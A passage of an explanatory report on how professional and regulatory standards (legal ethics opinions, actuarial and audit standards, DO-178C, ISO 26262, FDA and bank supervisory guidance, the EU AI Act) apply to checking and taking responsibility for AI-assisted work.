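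In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it relies on either.

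Better working conditions don't fully answer this objection. Even with unlimited time, a caseworker may not be able to tell whether a computer's estimate that someone will reoffend is right. Green's argument is weaker where the output can be checked against known facts, as when a lawyer with two hours and a database establishes that a case doesn't exist. So a signature is a reasonable safeguard for claims that a person can check. If nobody can check a prediction at the time of signing, the organisation needs evidence of the system's past accuracy, and the signer should answer only for using the system as intended.

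### What to record

A record of checking helps a conscientious signer show what they did. It should contain:

- the version of the draft and the AI tools that helped to produce it
- the source that someone opened for each claim, with the page, the date and the checker's name
- what the checker found and changed
- anything that nobody checked, and the reason
- who approved the final version, and when they received it

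An entry might read: "Citation 17. Opened the opinion, read pp. 410–414. Supports liability but not damages. Deleted 'and damages'. J.R., 3 March." At 30 seconds an entry, 40 citations would take 20 minutes to record. The time of receipt matters too, because it would show whether a local lawyer had two days or ten minutes to check a brief.

General descriptions of a firm's process are much less useful. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the court ordered a lawyer to describe in full how she had drafted two briefs with fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes her reply that she follows a "structured and diligent process" and checks citations manually. The judge called her claim to have done so for these briefs obviously false, because looking up any of the fabricated citations would have exposed it,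 and ordered her to pay $2,500. The lawyer in *Dec* couldn't find the brief she thought she had copied a passage from, and a note of its source would have settled the question.

A dishonest or hurried checker can invent entries in the record, so a supervisor should sometimes reopen a few of the sources. A record can also be damaging evidence if it shows that a partner filed a brief knowing that ten citations were unchecked. Firms should reduce that risk by finishing the checks before filing, not by going without a record. They should also take legal advice on how long to keep these records and whether an opponent could demand them.

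### Insurance

Holding someone responsible compensates the victim only if that person can pay. If a lawyer's mistake costs a client $500,000 and the lawyer has $100,000, the client loses at least $400,000 unless an insurer covers the rest. Professional liability insurance normally pays the difference.

Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and certain advertising claims, so they matter less for a faulty brief or audit. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. It was written for several kinds of policy, including the errors and omissions cover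 that professionals buy. A consultant with that exclusion might have no cover for an invented reference in a report, even if the same mistake by a human assistant would have been covered.

Such exclusions are optional, and many professional policies don't mention AI. A policy that covers negligent work, however it was done, would probably cover a missed AI error. But lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so a lawyer in Feldman's position might have to pay an award like MacMull's personally even if the insurer covered a malpractice claim by the client. The insurer may also refuse cover if it considers the conduct dishonest, which it could do after a finding of bad faith.

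Some insurers ask applicants whether they use AI and how they check its output. A firm that promises to verify every citation and then doesn't may give its insurer grounds to dispute a claim. Before renewing a policy, the firm should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the policy covers errors in AI-assisted work. It should also describe to the insurer only the checks its staff actually do.

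## How professional standards for tools apply to AI

Whoever signs AI-assisted work has to decide how much of it to check. Professional bodies dealt with much the same question before language models existed, because actuaries already relied on earthquake models they couldn't have built, and aircraft engineers used compilers they hadn't inspected. Their standards took two approaches. Lawyers, actuaries and auditors must understand a tool well enough to use it, and must check its output in proportion to the risk. Engineers who write software for aircraft or cars must either verify a tool's output or qualify the tool, which means documenting evidence that it is reliable enough to use without full checking.

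### Checking in proportion to risk

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted for their own lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing duties, such as competence, to generative AI. *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, a summary by the law firm Foley, explains that lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the technology but may draw on other people's expertise. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without appropriate independent verification may breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

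The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer tests the tool on a smaller set and finds those summaries accurate, they needn't necessarily read all the contracts. But the opinion doesn't specify how many to test, so a lawyer who checks 20 and one who checks 60 could both claim to have followed it. If 20 summaries chosen at random contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, or 56 bad summaries in a set of 400. If 60 contain no errors, the upper limit falls to 5%.

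The opinion also suggests that tools designed for legal work may need less verification, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with them. That seems risky, given how often such tools hallucinated in Magesh and colleagues' tests. A lawyer's good experience may only mean that nobody noticed the errors. Even if checking is proportionate, a lawyer must still read the cases in a brief, because courts require that separately.

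Actuaries have a more detailed standard for tools that other people built. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56) traces its history to the late 1990s, when insurers were setting premiums with earthquake and hurricane models developed by other professions. The current standard covers every kind of model. Its scope, as quoted in the Society of Actuaries' *Keep Up With the Standards*, includes an actuary who uses someone else's model and is responsible for the output.

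An actuary who can't see how a vendor's model works must still make a reasonable attempt to learn the model's original purpose, how it generally operates, what its results are most sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. The actuary should also disclose how much they relied on the model. ASOP 56 suggests validating the output by comparing it with past results or another model's output, and by changing key assumptions to see how the results change.

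Some of these standards apply well to language models. If an insurer's AI system estimates that open claims will cost $4 million, the actuary can give it the files from 2019 and compare its estimate with what those claims eventually cost. The actuary can also reword the question about the open claims. If the estimate rises to $5 million, that is a good reason not to rely on it. Learning how the system works in general helps less, because an actuary who knows that a model predicts text still can't tell which policy it will misread.

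### Audit evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of American listed companies. PCAOB (2024) amended two of them, on audit evidence and on responding to risk, to deal with software that analyses electronic data. For example, a program can compare two million sales with their invoices and payments and flag 4,000 mismatches. The PCAOB wanted to make auditors who use such analysis less likely to sign a report without enough evidence.

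The Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves the board's rules, says the amendments specify what auditors must do when a test turns up items that need investigation. Auditors therefore can't treat the 4,000 mismatches as noise just because there are many of them. The amendments also require that when auditors use one procedure for several purposes, such as spotting risks and gathering evidence, it is good enough for each purpose. Under the Federal Register notice, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the 2026 accounts are the first affected.

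Paragraph .10A has been contentious. It covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to its auditor, such as a file of bank transactions. The auditor must evaluate whether that information is reliable, including whether the company has altered it. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, asked the PCAOB for a delay, arguing that the paragraph isn't clear enough to implement (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The PCAOB issued a policy statement on implementing the paragraph the same year.

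The paragraph may matter more as companies use AI to process documents. Suppose a company's AI system reads scanned invoices and enters the amounts in a spreadsheet, and the auditor's software finds that the spreadsheet agrees with the accounts. The figures will also agree if both came from the same misreading, so the auditor has to go back to some of the scans.

Most other countries use international standards on auditing, and ISA 500 is the one that covers evidence. The board that writes the standards proposed a revision of ISA 500 in 2022 but later made it part of a wider project on evidence and responses to risk. Until that project produces a final text, auditors will keep using a version from the 2000s, which requires them to consider whether information is relevant and reliable.

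Britain's Financial Reporting Council issued guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, including advice on what to document. It also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools and found that they weren't formally monitoring the tools' effect on audit quality. This is a serious gap for any rule that calls for proportionate checking, because a firm that doesn't know how often a tool is wrong can't tell how much checking is proportionate.

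### Verifying the output or qualifying the tool

Aircraft software must meet the DO-178C standard, which grades it from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), developers who want to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it must qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330. If they verify all the output, they can use an unqualified tool, which could be a language model.

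DO-178C sets five levels of tool qualification, of which 1 is the most demanding:

| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also skip some other step because of the tool | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An AI system that wrote Level A code that nobody checked would therefore need the most demanding qualification. If it replaced a required human review of that code, it would need Level 5, or Level 4 if developers also used its results to skip other checks. A firm could add an AI reviewer without qualifying it, as long as the firm still did every required check.

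*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, describes what is needed to qualify a tool. Somebody must specify what the tool should do and what it doesn't cover, plan how to verify that, keep a process for reporting and resolving faults, and ensure that developers use exactly the qualified version. A few code generators have qualified at the highest level, including SCADE Suite KCG, which turns diagrams in a precisely defined language into code and always produces the same code from the same diagram.

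### Grading an AI code generator

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, links tools to checks more explicitly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the standard rates hazards by their severity, how often people are exposed to them, and how easily a driver could control them. The ratings run from A to D, with D the most serious. The standard also requires confidence in the software tools that developers use.

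To grade a tool, a team asks whether a fault in it could introduce an error into a safety-related part, or fail to detect one. Then it asks how likely it is to prevent or catch the fault. The two answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | High confidence of catching the fault | Medium confidence | Anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault can't affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Fault can affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

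A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

A carmaker might have a language model write 50 functions for a brake controller, with the hazard rated D. A wrong function could release the brakes, so a fault can affect safety.

With full independent testing, engineers who haven't seen the code write tests from the requirements and confirm that the tests exercise every branch. Someone else reviews the code, and the team runs it on real brake hardware. Much of this is standard practice for handwritten code at this rating. If the team can justify high confidence that these checks would catch a fault, the model is at TCL1 and the carmaker doesn't have to qualify it.

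Without the tests, the code goes straight into the controller and a fault is found only by chance, which puts the model at TCL3. For a hazard rated D, the methods ISO 26262 recommends most strongly are validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard. The carmaker can't redo another company's development, so it would have to validate the model.

Validating the tool is likely to be much more work than testing each function. Suppose the independent tests take six hours for each of the 50 brake functions, or 300 hours in all. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one function in 1,000 is faulty, the carmaker would need to check about 3,000 trial functions without finding a single fault. At two hours each, validation would take 6,000 hours, 20 times as long as the tests. Even if only one function in 1,000 were faulty, there would be a 5% chance that at least one of the 50 brake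 functions was wrong.

The tests could give a better result even with a much worse model. If 5% of the model's functions were faulty and the tests caught 99% of the faults, the chance that at least one fault remained would be about 2.5%. If the tests caught only 90%, it would be about 22%. ISO 26262 doesn't define "high" confidence numerically, so the team has to make its own case, perhaps by planting faults and counting how many the tests catch.

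Partial testing might justify only medium confidence, which gives TCL2. At rating D, the standard most strongly recommends the same methods for TCL2 and TCL3, so partial testing helps little. It helps more at rating C, where TCL2 lets teams rely more on experience from earlier use of the tool.

The grade also depends on who writes the tests. If the model wrote both the code and the tests, the team couldn't claim high confidence, because both might contain the same mistake. The software that runs the tests also needs its own grade, because it could report a failed test as a pass.

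### Why language models are hard to qualify

Most tools that engineers qualify behave consistently. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed developers to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A language model may write different code each time it gets the same request. Developers can sometimes configure it to produce the same code each time, but that code can contain the same mistake each time, and a slightly reworded request may still change the code.

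Variation also makes known faults harder to avoid. When engineers learn that a compiler mishandles one type of loop, they can record the fault and stop using that loop. When a language model confuses milliseconds with microseconds in one function in 500, there may be no pattern to the errors, in which case a report of the fault won't help the next engineer avoid it.

Vendors' updates are probably the biggest practical obstacle. *ESBMC* notes that a tool may need to be qualified again after each release that changes its capabilities, and considers this an acute problem even for a conventional program under active development. The carmaker's 6,000 hours would keep three engineers busy for a year, by which time the vendor might have withdrawn the model. The carmaker could keep the same version for as long as it liked by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It would miss out on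 improvements, but that may be worthwhile for a narrow, stable task.

Tool standards are also hard to apply to a chatbot because the range of possible requests is so wide. A compiler accepts programs in one defined language, so its developers can say what it should do with each construct. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a chatbot that drafts both brake code and supplier contracts. A company could narrow the use, for example by having the model convert requirements tables in a fixed format into test cases. Trials on a few thousand tables would then be reasonable evidence of how well the model will convert the next one, but not of how well it drafts contracts.

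New engineering standards for AI mostly cover AI built into a product, rather than AI used to write its code. The August 2026 paper on autonomous-vehicle software describes ISO/PAS 8800 as extending ISO 26262 to AI systems inside vehicles. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) notes that ED-324/ARP6983, a planned aviation standard for developing components that use machine learning, is still a draft. An engineer who asks a chatbot to write ordinary code still has to work from the older rules.

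Tan proposes choosing AI's role and a method of assurance separately for each unit of work. For some units, a program checks the output against a fixed specification. For others, a person decides, a statistical test sets the threshold for acceptance, an established tool does the job, or AI takes no part. To try this, Tan divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt.

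The stress analysis went less smoothly. Software for this analysis divides a part into small pieces, and engineers repeat the calculation with smaller pieces to see whether the answer stops changing much. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that they had stopped changing, so under Tan's rules the question went to an engineer instead of being recorded as a pass. This is one author-led case, and Tan claims no certification or gain in productivity. Still, it illustrates why it helps to decide beforehand what evidence will count, since people are tempted to accept a favourable number.

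### Whether a doctor can review the basis

American law uses a similar idea to decide which medical software needs regulating as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria for software that gives recommendations to health professionals. If it meets all four, it isn't a medical device and escapes the Food and Drug Administration's device rules:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
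2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that suggests an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can fall outside the definition of a medical device. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is still a device. Software that reads mammograms is a device however clearly it shows the basis for its results.

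The fourth criterion resembles ISO 26262's second question, because the maker has less to prove about the software if somebody else can catch its mistakes. National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. Urgency matters because a doctor has time to read a guideline when choosing a long-term blood pressure drug, but not when treating a cardiac arrest.

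According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers meet the criterion by identifying the software's intended use, the patients it suits and the inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. These facts are useful, but they don't show why the software recommended this antibiotic for this patient. A language model would help more by showing the test results and the guideline passage behind its recommendation, so that the doctor could compare them.

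The criterion concerns the review that the software is intended to allow, but doctors might not do that review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA now considers automation bias as part of this criterion, which is sensible. But in the trial in Pakistan, faulty recommendations misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output. The FDA could ask makers of riskier software to run similar trials with deliberate errors and report how many errors doctors catch.

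### Banks

Until 2026, the nearest thing to a general standard for tools was American bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, which covered the statistical models that banks use to price loans or detect fraud. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before first use, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. Independent reviewers should have the expertise to challenge the model and enough influence to get it changed. These principles also apply to vendors' models, even if the bank can't see the code.

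This works well for a model that predicts 2% of borrowers will default, because if 4% do, the bank knows something is wrong. A letter to a customer contains no such number to compare. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds that failing to follow the guidance won't by itself bring supervisory criticism. It says the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

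Examiners soon received separate material on the excluded systems. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers. In November OCC (2026) released a framework for its own examiners that uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

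Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for sorting AI uses into four tiers, including whether the action can be reversed, how independently the system acts, and how explainable it is. Under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a vendor changes it. The framework also covers whether the people overseeing a high-risk system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. These are close to the conditions for holding a signer responsible.

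None of this binds banks. The OCC says in a footnote that it prepared the framework with AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. It should have identified that person to meet the standard of named accountability.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

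A tool that helps a judge research the law is on the high-risk list, but one that helps a lawyer draft a brief usually isn't. This makes some sense, because a judge's mistake can decide the case. But both tools may use the same model, so the model's vendor could have different duties depending on the customer.

These duties were due to apply to most of the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

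Those standards will have to define "effective" oversight. Telling a caseworker about automation bias would be easy, but probably not enough. A provider could also plant errors in a set of outputs and publish the share that overseers catch, which would provide some of the evidence Green asks for.

### Whether AI needs its own standards

Many people in regulated professions think the existing rules are mostly sufficient. Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can already use some of their tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, argues that the April guidance left AI out because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that existing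 expectations about risk still apply.

There are good reasons to apply existing professional standards for tools to AI. A wrong total does the same harm whether a language model or a spreadsheet produced it, and rules based on consequences cover both. A separate AI standard would have to define AI, and firms would spend time arguing about which programs it covered. It might also describe problems that the next generation of models no longer has.

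Critics reply that general principles leave the hard decisions to the firms. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint about banks and AI agents, and cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That percentage is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021. But the complaint is fair. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that even the OCC's framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

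The existing standards seem good enough when somebody verifies the output. DO-178C and ISO 26262 can already accommodate verified code from a language model, and a lawyer who opens every cited case doesn't need a new rule about chatbots. The standards work much less well for a firm that wants to skip some of the checking. Engineers' qualification rules suit tools that stay the same, and rules that call for proportionate checking don't specify how much is enough. A release rule like Cho and Sun's could help such a firm with one defined use, but only until the vendor changes the model.

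This would change if someone showed that one version's results reliably predict the next version's. Regulators could then accept a short retest after each update, and the older standards would need little more than guidance. If small updates often cause new kinds of error, vendors should have to give notice of changes and keep old versions available, because no lawyer or doctor can arrange that alone.

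Professional bodies could make their existing rules more specific without a separate standard. The ABA could add to its contract example that the lawyer should test the tool on at least 60 randomly chosen contracts, and test it again when the vendor changes the model. Each test would take 20 hours at 20 minutes per contract. A lawyer with 100 contracts might as well read them all, but one with 10,000 would save more than 3,000 hours by testing instead.
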